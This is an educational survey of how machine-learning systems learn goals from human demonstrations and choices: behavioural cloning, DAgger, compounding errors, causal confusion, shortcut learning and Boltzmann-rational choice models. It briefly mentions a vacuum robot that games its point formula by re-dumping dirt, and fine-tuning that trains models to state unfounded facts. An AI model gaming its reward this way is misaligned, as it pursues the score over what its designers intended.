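# Learning goals from human demonstrations and choices: imitation, preference alignment and incentive modelling

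## Three ways to learn a goal from what people do

Machine-learning systems that act, such as robots, self-driving cars and chatbots, need a standard for acting well. Their designers can write it as a formula that adds points for good outcomes and subtracts them for bad ones, or have the system learn it from people. There are three broad approaches to learning it. Imitation copies an expert's actions. Preference alignment tunes a system towards the options people choose. Incentive modelling infers the rewards and penalties that would make people's behaviour sensible. All three aim at the intended goal, which is what the people who supply the data or use the system want it to achieve, but they learn about that goal only from behaviour. Behaviour is sometimes poor evidence of a goal, so a system can reproduce or explain it very well and still pursue something nobody wanted.

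### Why a goal is hard to write down

The first difficulty arises in driving, where the aims of arriving soon, keeping a safe distance and not changing lanes too often conflict. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng note that it may be hard to specify exactly how to trade off such aims. Few drivers could say how many seconds of delay an extra metre of distance is worth, although they make this trade-off whenever they follow another car.

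The second difficulty is that an optimiser maximises the formula exactly as written. In a well-known example, a vacuum robot earns points each time it cleans up dirt, so its highest-scoring plan is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that optimisation can exploit any hand-written score in undesirable ways. They add that letting a robot learn by trial and error can be expensive or, near people, unsafe.

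An expert can often demonstrate a task more easily than anyone can specify it, and people also reveal much about their goals without meaning to. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give examples in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Someone who pushes a robot arm aside shows how the arm should move in general, and shoes aligned at the door show that somebody cared enough to arrange them. Following earlier work, they treat even a hand-written formula as evidence about what its author wanted.

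Gammelli and colleagues advise against relying on demonstrations when the expert is poor or inconsistent. They also note that trial and error may work better when a good simulator makes practice inexpensive and safe.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

In an invented example, a person walks to a café for lunch on ten days. On seven of them she takes the short road, which passes a doughnut shop, and she stops at the shop on four of those seven days. On the other three days she takes a longer road.

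The *state*, s, is where she is at a given moment and whatever else affects what she does next. An *action*, a, is what she does in that state, such as turning into the short road at the junction or going into the shop when she reaches its door. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. A *demonstration* is a record of the states an expert encountered and the actions the expert took in them.

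A *reward function*, R(s, a), gives a number to an action in a state. The number measures only the immediate gain or loss, and a sensible walker may accept a loss now for a larger gain later. What an optimiser maximises is therefore the total over time, called the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. For example, a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 three steps later give a return of 1 + 7.29 = 8.29 with γ = 0.9, but only 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 with γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 only the present step counts, and at γ = 1 all steps count equally. A value below 1 also keeps the return finite when the activity has no fixed end, provided the rewards are bounded.

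Both the policy and the world's response to it usually involve some chance, so the quantity to maximise is the expected return. Reinforcement learning means finding a policy with a high expected return through trial and error. It needs a reward function to start from, which is missing when nobody can write the goal down.

### What each approach estimates

Imitation estimates the policy π. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict the expert's action from the state, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a picture. The procedure uses no reward function.

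Preference alignment estimates a score that predicts people's choices. People compare two outputs or courses of action and pick the better one, and a model learns to give higher scores to the options they tend to pick. Training then pushes the system towards high-scoring outputs. The score can predict these choices without any account of why people make them.

Incentive modelling estimates a reward function that explains behaviour. Here the term covers inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and related methods that infer the rewards of several people whose actions affect one another. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function to learn a policy, whereas IRL uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good idea. The system can then plan with this reward function in situations the person never faced.

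From the lunch walks, a copier would learn to choose the short road with probability 0.7 and, once outside the shop, to go in with probability 4/7. A choice learner would learn scores that put the short road above the long one and stopping slightly above walking past. An incentive learner would learn rewards and penalties that make sense of a mix of choices like hers, perhaps some pleasure in doughnuts and a small penalty for each minute of walking. Other rewards and penalties would fit the same ten days.

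These differences matter when circumstances change. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but that doesn't tell the robot what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot could learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply it to streets that aren't in the examples. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the researchers Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

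That advantage depends on having inferred the right reward function. A wrong one transfers just as readily, and to infer any reward function at all the learner must assume something about how a person's goals lead to her actions. Behavioural cloning needs no such assumption, and it is simple to run, though its small errors can compound once they carry it into unfamiliar states. (The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues files both methods under "imitation learning", a common usage. "Imitation" in what follows means copying the policy.)

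### The noisy-rationality rule

An assumption about how goals produce choices is called a human model. The simplest one holds that people always take the best option, and the lunch walks break it at once. If the short road is better, the three days on the long road make no sense, and the only reward functions that survive are those that rate the two roads exactly equal. Most work on learning from choices therefore uses a softer assumption, noisy rationality:

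P(c) ∝ exp(β R(c))

P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and R(c) is the reward of that option, totalled over all its steps if it has several. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the actual probability is exp(β R(c)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the available options. The probability rises steeply with reward, but every option has some chance of being chosen. Researchers often call this rule Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still presents it as the standard model of human choice.

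The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose there are two options and one is worth 1 unit more than the other. At β = 0 she picks at random, 50:50. At β = 1 she picks the better option 73% of the time, at β = 3 about 95%, and as β grows without limit she approaches perfect choice. In that limit, as Jeon and colleagues show, the probabilities turn into plain constraints, under which the chosen option must have a reward at least as high as every alternative. (For two options the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, the usual basis for learning a reward from comparisons.)

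To infer rewards from choices, a learner starts with a range of candidate reward functions and gives more weight to those that make the observed choices likely under the rule. If a person takes the short road seven times and the long road three times, the best fit at β = 1 is a reward for the short road that is ln(7/3), or about 0.85 units, higher than for the long one. At β = 2, the best-fitting difference is half that, about 0.42. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in reward, so someone has to set β, or the scale of the rewards, by other means.

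The answer also depends on which options the learner thinks the person was choosing between. In a comparison, the person sees both options, but for a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues treat the options as every course of action the expert could have taken, a set that nobody lists or observes. Even switching a robot off can be treated as a choice over letting it continue, which is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do had a low reward. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a learner can get an unobserved set of options wrong and therefore infer the wrong reward.

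The lunch walks show how easily this happens. If we treat the record as a choice between two roads, the short road leads by 0.85. If we treat the same ten days as a choice among three whole walks, the counts are four for the short road with a doughnut stop, three for the short road without one, and three for the long road. At β = 1, the walk with the doughnut now leads the other two by ln(4/3), about 0.29. The short road without a doughnut ties with the long road, so the short road as such no longer has an advantage.

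Several arguments support the exponential form. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that it satisfies Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Other researchers have derived it by assuming that working out which option is best takes effort. Jeon and colleagues derive it for someone who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β.

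The rule still does not describe people accurately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human departures from the best choice are often systematic. For example, people answer differently depending on how a question is framed, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A single noise level cannot represent errors that consistently go in one direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the rule but proposes adjusting β, which most methods hold fixed, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less.

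Even when people do follow the rule, assuming the wrong β harms learning, and guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this on simulated people who followed the rule exactly, giving demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. Learners that assumed too high a β recovered the reward poorly, while too low a β did less harm. Suppose the short road to the café is worth 1 unit more to her, and one day she takes the long road anyway. A learner that assumes β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 27%, so it treats the choice as only weak evidence against the true reward function. At β = 5 the probability is 0.7%, and the learner comes close to discarding the true reward function because of one unusual choice. A cautious designer who doesn't know β should therefore guess low.

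### Where the ideas come from

The oldest source is the economists' idea of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave such ideas mathematical backing by proving that a numerical utility function can represent any preferences that obey certain axioms of consistency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the assumptions of today's reward learning to this tradition. In control engineering, Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which performance measures would make a given controller the best possible one, and found all of them for a class of simple linear systems. In 2000 Ng and Russell posed the corresponding problem for states, actions and rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave three methods for extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. Imitation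 has more practical roots in early self-driving vehicles. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, described a small neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a direction of travel. He trained it on simulated pictures of roads, and it then followed real roads under certain conditions. In 1990 his *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reported that the network could learn to drive a modified Chevy van in under five minutes from a human driver's responses to the road.

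## Copying expert actions, and how small errors grow

Behavioural cloning, the method behind ALVINN, treats copying an expert as a prediction problem, but a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. One wrong prediction can lead to a state that no demonstration covers, where the next prediction is more likely to be wrong.

### Behavioural cloning step by step

The expert performs the task n times, and each demonstration gives a list of pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on up to the last step, T. The designer picks a family of policies, usually a neural network whose adjustable weights turn a state into a probability for each action. Training then looks for the weights that make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising the log loss:

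L(π) = −Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over every step of every demonstration. An action adds nothing to the loss if the policy gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

For the seven short and three long lunch walks, a policy that takes the short road with probability p has a loss of −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p). The loss is 6.93 at p = 0.5 and 7.65 at p = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 6.11 at p = 0.7. The best-fitting policy therefore reproduces her mixture of choices, whether or not the long road was a mistake. For actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, designers often minimise the squared difference between the predicted action and the expert's.

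Once training ends, the policy runs on its own. At each step it receives the current state and outputs an action, and the world moves to a new state. A neural network will output an action in any state, but it has been trained only on states the expert visited.

### Supervised fine-tuning is the same procedure

Companies that build chatbots usually start from a language model that has learned to continue text, and then train it on example answers. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The state is the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the expert is whoever wrote the example answer. The world's response is trivial, since the chosen token simply joins the end of the text. For a prompt x and an example answer y₁, y₂, … the loss is:

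L(π) = −Σ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the cloning loss with new names for the state and action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) likewise describes log-loss cloning as the basis of language modelling. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. Minimising the loss therefore makes complete example answers more probable.

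During training, the text before each token comes from the example, but in use it comes from the model itself, including any mistakes it has already made. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use.

### Why ALVINN needed examples of recovery

Pomerleau anticipated this difficulty in 1988, when ALVINN was still learning from simulated pictures. He hoped to train it on a person's driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

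By 1990 ALVINN was learning from a human driver, with the latest camera image as the state and the driver's steering direction as the action. A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the record contained no examples of steering back from the edge. Pomerleau generated the missing examples from the real images. Because he knew the camera's position and angle, software could shift and rotate each image to show the road as it would look from up to 1.25 metres to either side, or with the van turned by up to 6 degrees. Each image gave 14 variants, and for each variant a simple steering model calculated the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

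A long straight stretch could also make the network lose what it had learned about curves, because the images were nearly identical. Pomerleau therefore stored 200 images and had each new one replace an old one with a similar steering direction, which kept examples of rare sharp turns in the set. Once trained, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

This solution requires knowing what the camera would have recorded from another position and what the right correction would have been. Both can be calculated using geometry for a van on a road, but there is no comparable formula for folding a towel or writing a proof.

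### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from small errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε per step. Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert. The chance of at least one mistake in the whole run is therefore at most T × ε, and a run with a mistake can cost at most T more than the expert's run. Multiplying the two gives:

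J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert's policy. One factor of T appears because the learner can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and the other because a single mistake can cause errors at up to T steps.

For example, suppose a policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step of a 100-step task and never recovers from a slip. It is on course at step t only if it has avoided slipping t times in a row, so its chance of being off course is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summed over the 100 steps, this gives an expected total of about 37 steps off course. If every slip were corrected immediately, the expected total would be 1.

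| Error per step | Length of task | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, immediate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114.3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the length of a run nearly quadruples the number of steps off course. At 1%, doubling only triples that number, because most of the longer runs go off course well before the end.

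The last two columns differ because of how much harm one mistake can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measure this harm with u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy's error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. On a wide, empty road u is small, so the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. On a cliff path u can be as large as T, so the bound again grows with T². To use this bound, a designer needs a policy that is accurate in the states it reaches itself, but the demonstrations cover only the states the expert reaches.

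### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm that collects the missing data. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and it works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns from these demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included. In early rounds the expert may take control at random steps, so that a poor policy does not spend the whole round in irrelevant states.
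3. For every state visited, the expert records the action she would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. If no policy in the family can copy the expert in those states, ε stays high and more rounds do not help.

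Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, in which a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never included a state right next to one. When DAgger policies reached such states, the expert supplied the right action, and the policies learned to get free.

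The method requires the expert to judge thousands of situations that she did not create and would usually have avoided. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, so labels were easy to get. Foster and colleagues note that this kind of access to an expert can be costly or infeasible in many applications. On a real road, step 2 also means letting a poor policy drive the car.

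A third experiment by Ross and colleagues is closer to language. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous answer as a clue to the next. It identified 82% of letters correctly without this clue, 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when DAgger trained it on its own guesses. The gain from DAgger was small, but only a small part of the program's input depended on its own guesses. In a long answer from a language model, nearly all the preceding text can be the model's own.

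On-policy distillation is the counterpart of DAgger for language models. A student model writes an answer to a prompt. A stronger teacher model then processes that answer and computes, at each position, the probability it would give to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, often by minimising the following quantity (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) at each position:

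Σ π_student(v) ln [π_student(v) / π_teacher(v)]

The sum runs over all possible tokens v. The student then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. "On-policy" means that the training texts come from the student's own policy.

Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54" in the second line of a solution. The correct solutions used for SFT include no example that continues from this line. The teacher can still compute probabilities for the next token, and a good teacher will give higher probability to words that correct the product. Because the teacher is a program, it can label every token without a person's help. It also supplies a full set of probabilities for each token, whereas DAgger's expert supplies one action. But the student also copies the teacher's errors, and the teacher's own predictions may be poor after text unlike its training data.

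### When a longer task brings no extra penalty

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how much reward a policy loses after learning from n demonstrations, and found that the length of the task can drop out altogether. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ:

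expected loss of reward ≤ 8R ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies in the family. With R = 1, a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most 0.14 with 95% confidence, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The log loss of a demonstration measures the probability of its complete sequence of actions, as in the three-token answer above. Minimising it therefore controls the chance that the copy and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. Until they first disagree, both pass through the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, and moving from the expert's states to the copy's adds no error.

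This is consistent with the quadratic bound. Suppose a given number of demonstrations keeps the chance of any slip in a run at about 10%, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. If slips are spread evenly, the error rate per step is about 0.1% in the shorter task but only 0.01% in the longer one. Without recovery, the expected time off course is then 4.9 steps in the shorter task and about 48 in the longer one, which grows in proportion to length.

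The result depends on several conditions:

- The family of policies must contain the expert's policy.
- The same weights must serve at every step, as they do in the networks behind chatbots. If each step has its own separate policy, |Π| grows with length and an extra factor of T returns.
- The total reward must stay bounded as the task gets longer, as when a run earns one point for finishing. If every step can earn a point, R grows with T, and the loss grows in proportion to length but still not with its square.

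The guarantee is weaker for experts who vary their actions at random. If every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, training imitators on runs of different lengths. The imitators did no worse on longer runs. Length also had little effect in simplified text generation tests, though those results were less clear.

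They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, even interactive methods, which can question the expert as DAgger does, cannot improve on this guarantee. DAgger's success with the kart is consistent with this proof because the first condition probably didn't hold there. The kart's controller was a simple linear formula applied to a 25 × 19 pixel image, and it probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues also expect interactive methods to have practical benefits that their theory leaves out.

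### Why continuous actions are harder

A model that chooses among tokens or buttons can realistically aim to match the expert exactly. When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the model will differ slightly from the expert at almost every step, for example by steering at 3.01 degrees where the expert steers at 3. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that learners in this setting cannot in general achieve the exact match that the earlier proofs require, so the guarantees from those proofs do not apply.

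Errors can grow much faster than quadratically. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems that look easy to control, because disturbances die away by themselves and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. They proved that for some such systems, any smooth copy that reacts only to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise, makes exponentially larger errors in use than on the expert's data. For example, a deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches 0.12 after 50 steps and 13.8 after 100. Each demonstration in the theorem lasts as long as the task, so the growth does not come from recordings that stop too early.

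The argument uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which world it is in, and each expert's reactions keep her own world stable but would destabilize the other. Any reactions the learner picks will amplify errors in at least one world. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert. In a simulation of a system like this, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

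The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice. Other kinds of policy, or demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states, might still avoid exponential error growth. But if disturbances grow when the system is left alone, no policy or algorithm can avoid it with ordinary demonstrations.

### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

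*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analysed two remedies that robotics researchers already used. With action chunking, the policy observes the state, predicts a sequence of several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. In the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues studied, the policy's own faulty reactions amplify the errors, so reacting less often can help, even though more frequent feedback might be expected to allow quicker corrections.

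Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth when the system is stable without feedback. Their definition of stability compares two runs with states xₜ and x′ₜ and actions uₜ and u′ₜ:

|xₜ − x′ₜ| ≤ C ρᵗ⁻¹ |x₁ − x′₁| + C Σ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ |uₖ − u′ₖ|

C is a constant, ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the earlier steps k. Both an initial difference and the effect of each wrong action shrink by a factor of ρ per step. At ρ = 0.8, about 11% of a disturbance's effect is left after ten steps, so errors have time to fade during a chunk before the policy reacts again. Many robot arms behave this way because the policy only chooses target positions and a fast, conventional controller moves the arm to them. However, the robot cannot respond to a surprise until the chunk ends.

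If the system is not stable by itself, the demonstrations have to change, and the remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions in some of them. The noise pushes the system slightly off its usual path, so the recording includes the expert's corrections. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the expert can recover from small disturbances, noise of a fixed size is enough, and there is no need to run the learner and question the expert in rounds. In one simulated running task, noisy demonstrations did about as well as more elaborate methods that work in rounds. In a simulated humanoid task, DAgger could do worse, partly because its early policies performed badly.

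### How current robots learn to recover

Vision-language-action models start from a network trained on web images and text and learn to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that action chunking is now standard in the models that handle objects. Most models that steer robots from place to place still predict one step at a time.

Chunking does not teach a robot what to do after it drops something. Most of these models still learn only from successful demonstrations, as Liufu, Guo and colleagues note in *RePO-VLA* (2026). They tested one such model, π0.5, on ten simulated two-armed tasks, and held its gripper open for about a second just as it began to grasp. It succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 27% to 34% without the disturbance, depending on how much the scene varied. Training it on recoveries as well raised its success rate under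 the disturbance to between 37% and 43%.

How the recoveries enter the training data matters a great deal. A recording of a recovery starts with the mistake, and a policy that copies the whole recording learns the mistake too. It may even come to treat the mistake as the cue for the correction, a case of causal confusion. On a real towel-folding task, adding raw recordings of this kind cut the success rate from 40% to 0%. (DAgger avoids this problem, since it pairs each state with the expert's action and discards the learner's.)

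Liufu and colleagues deal with the problem in two stages. They first cut each recording at the point where the correction begins and train only on what follows. They then train on the full recordings with a score for each moment, from 0 for actions that lead into the mistake to 1 for successful or corrective actions. The policy receives this score as an extra input, which is fixed at 1 when the policy is used after training.

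On four real tasks, with a person disturbing each run once, π0.5 succeeded 20% of the time. The first stage alone raised this to 37.5%, and both stages together raised it to 30%. Each task had ten runs, so the two versions differ by three runs out of 40. The paper's headline rise from 20% to 75% comes from two of the tasks and uses four times as many recovery recordings. On the towel task, the gain depended on the scores, since the same enlarged data gave 70% success under disturbance with them and 20% without them.

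RECAP, a 2025 method from the company Physical Intelligence, also uses data of mixed quality, combining demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' interventions. It adds reinforcement learning to imitation by giving the policy information on how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest of its tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. Liufu and colleagues reproduced part of RECAP and compared it with their own method on pouring water and folding towels, using equal amounts of recovery data. Their method succeeded 65% of the time under disturbance, compared with 60% for RECAP, and 70% of the time without disturbance, compared with 75% for RECAP. Liufu and colleagues do not claim that their robots can recover from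 kinds of failure missing from the training data, and they did not test cases such as heavily obscured objects or misused tools.

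## What a copied policy misses about the expert's purpose

A copied policy can fail because small errors grow during a run. It can also fail because it has learned the wrong rule, one that matches the expert's actions in the demonstrations but has little to do with why she took them. More demonstrations of the same kind usually don't help, because the wrong rule fits those too.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

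*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving policies that use the same kind of network and learn from the same demonstrations. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both policies predict the expert's actions well, but the one with the dashboard in its images drives badly because it has learned to brake only when the light is already on, though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

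Such a rule can look accurate. Suppose a recording lasts 1,000 steps and includes ten stops, with the brake on for ten steps each time. The light shows whether the driver braked at the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first step of each stop, when the light is still off, and at the first step afterwards, when it is still on. That makes 20 errors in 1,000 steps, so the rule is 98% accurate. But a car that follows it never brakes, because only braking turns the light on.

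Testing the policy on demonstrations held back from training does not expose the problem, because the expert is driving in those recordings too and the light still coincides with braking.

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, it improved predictions of the expert's moves in recordings not used in training but lowered the score in actual play.

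De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in a driving test that Dequan Wang and colleagues ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but drove only about half as far. It also averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the counts varied widely. The recent path is useful for driving, but it also shows what the driver has just done, and repeating that action is usually a good prediction of what she will do next.

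One proposed remedy is to experiment. A program breaks each observation into separate features, any subset of which might be the expert's real reasons for acting. The designer then trains a single network with random features hidden, so that it can act on any subset. To find the right one, the designer can run the policy with different subsets and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what she would do in the states where the policy's action depends most on the subset. Pong's images gave 30 features and about a billion subsets, too many to try one by one, so the method estimates how much each feature helps or hurts the result.

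On two simpler tasks, both versions found the right features. The version using trial runs needed only tens of them, and the version that queried the expert needed far fewer queries than DAgger. On the Atari games, only the trial runs worked, perhaps because agreement with the expert imperfectly predicts a high score. But comparing trial runs requires a score for each run, and designers often turn to imitation because they have no score. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) avoids the need for scores or expert queries by varying the states in which runs begin and using the results to find and mask the confusing features.

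Camera images rarely split cleanly into independent features. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, adapted the method to work without such a split. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one hand to the other, with six irrelevant cubes on the table. When they removed the six cubes, a standard policy's performance dropped sharply. Their version's performance dropped much less, and it did about as well as a policy trained on randomly varied scenes.

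### Shortcuts in general-purpose robot policies

Even large and varied datasets can create such false links. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many separate projects. They told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. Each project had recorded a few tasks in its own surroundings, so a policy could often guess the task from the look of the scene and ignore the instruction.

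Xing and colleagues calculate how much the scene gives away when a dataset consists of two equal parts that share no scenes and no tasks:

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

Ī runs from 0, when the scene gives no information about the task, to 1, when it fully determines the task. C measures the variety within the parts. It is the sum, over all the parts, of the entropy of the scenes and the entropy of the tasks, in bits. With one scene and one task in each part, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally common scenes and four equally common tasks in each part, C is 8 and Ī falls to a third. Ī can fall further if the parts share some scenes or tasks.

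Xing and colleagues then tested this on a real robot arm with π0, an earlier model in the same series as π0.5. In the training data, one camera was always paired with one object and its instruction, and a second camera with another object and its instruction. The test swapped these pairings. They measured how often the robot succeeded and how strongly it tended to do the task paired with the camera in training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

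| Training data | Tendency to follow the camera | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two objects, plus generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked, even though the new recordings never showed the first two objects from the other side, because the camera position no longer determined the task.

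More varied data can also make a policy generalize worse. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success on new combinations of task and position fell to zero. Data collectors therefore have to vary the surroundings independently of the task. Xing and colleagues did not test their remedies on the full collection, where nobody knows exactly which shortcuts the policies have learned.

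### When the expert knows or can do more than the learner

Sometimes the reason for an action is missing from the record. Suppose the woman who walks to the café takes the long road only when a friend has texted her that the short one is flooded. A policy copied from her choices at the junction, without her texts, learns to take the short road with probability 0.7, the same rate as hers. It still takes the short road on 70% of flooded days and makes a pointless detour on 30% of dry days. Recording more walks would not help, because the texts would still be missing.

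Statisticians call an unrecorded influence of this kind a hidden confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the brake light in these terms. A hazard makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. The light is evidence of a hazard while the expert drives, but once the policy drives, it shows only that the policy has braked. A policy that still takes the light as a sign of danger may go on braking for no reason. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls this error causal delusion.

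Supervised fine-tuning carries a similar risk. Someone who writes an example answer may look up a date first, but the example contains only the date, stated with confidence. If the model didn't learn that date in earlier training, fine-tuning on the example can train it to state dates it has no basis for.

The expert may also have abilities that the learner lacks. A driver might overtake on a short stretch of clear road because her car accelerates quickly. A policy that copies her actions in a loaded van could leave the van facing oncoming traffic. Her purpose was to pass safely, which in the van would have meant waiting.

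One remedy is to give the learner the missing information, such as the texts. Another is to have the expert demonstrate with the learner's equipment, for instance by driving the van remotely with only its camera feed to go by. Asking the expert for corrections, as DAgger does, helps with the van because she can judge what it should do. It does little for the walks if she still checks her phone before answering.

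### Whether a copy can beat its teachers

The log loss rewards a policy for matching its teachers, mistakes included. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a policy trained this way can still outperform its teachers. They trained networks to predict the next character in written records of online games between players rated below a certain limit. They did not give the networks a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each network, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

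The network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

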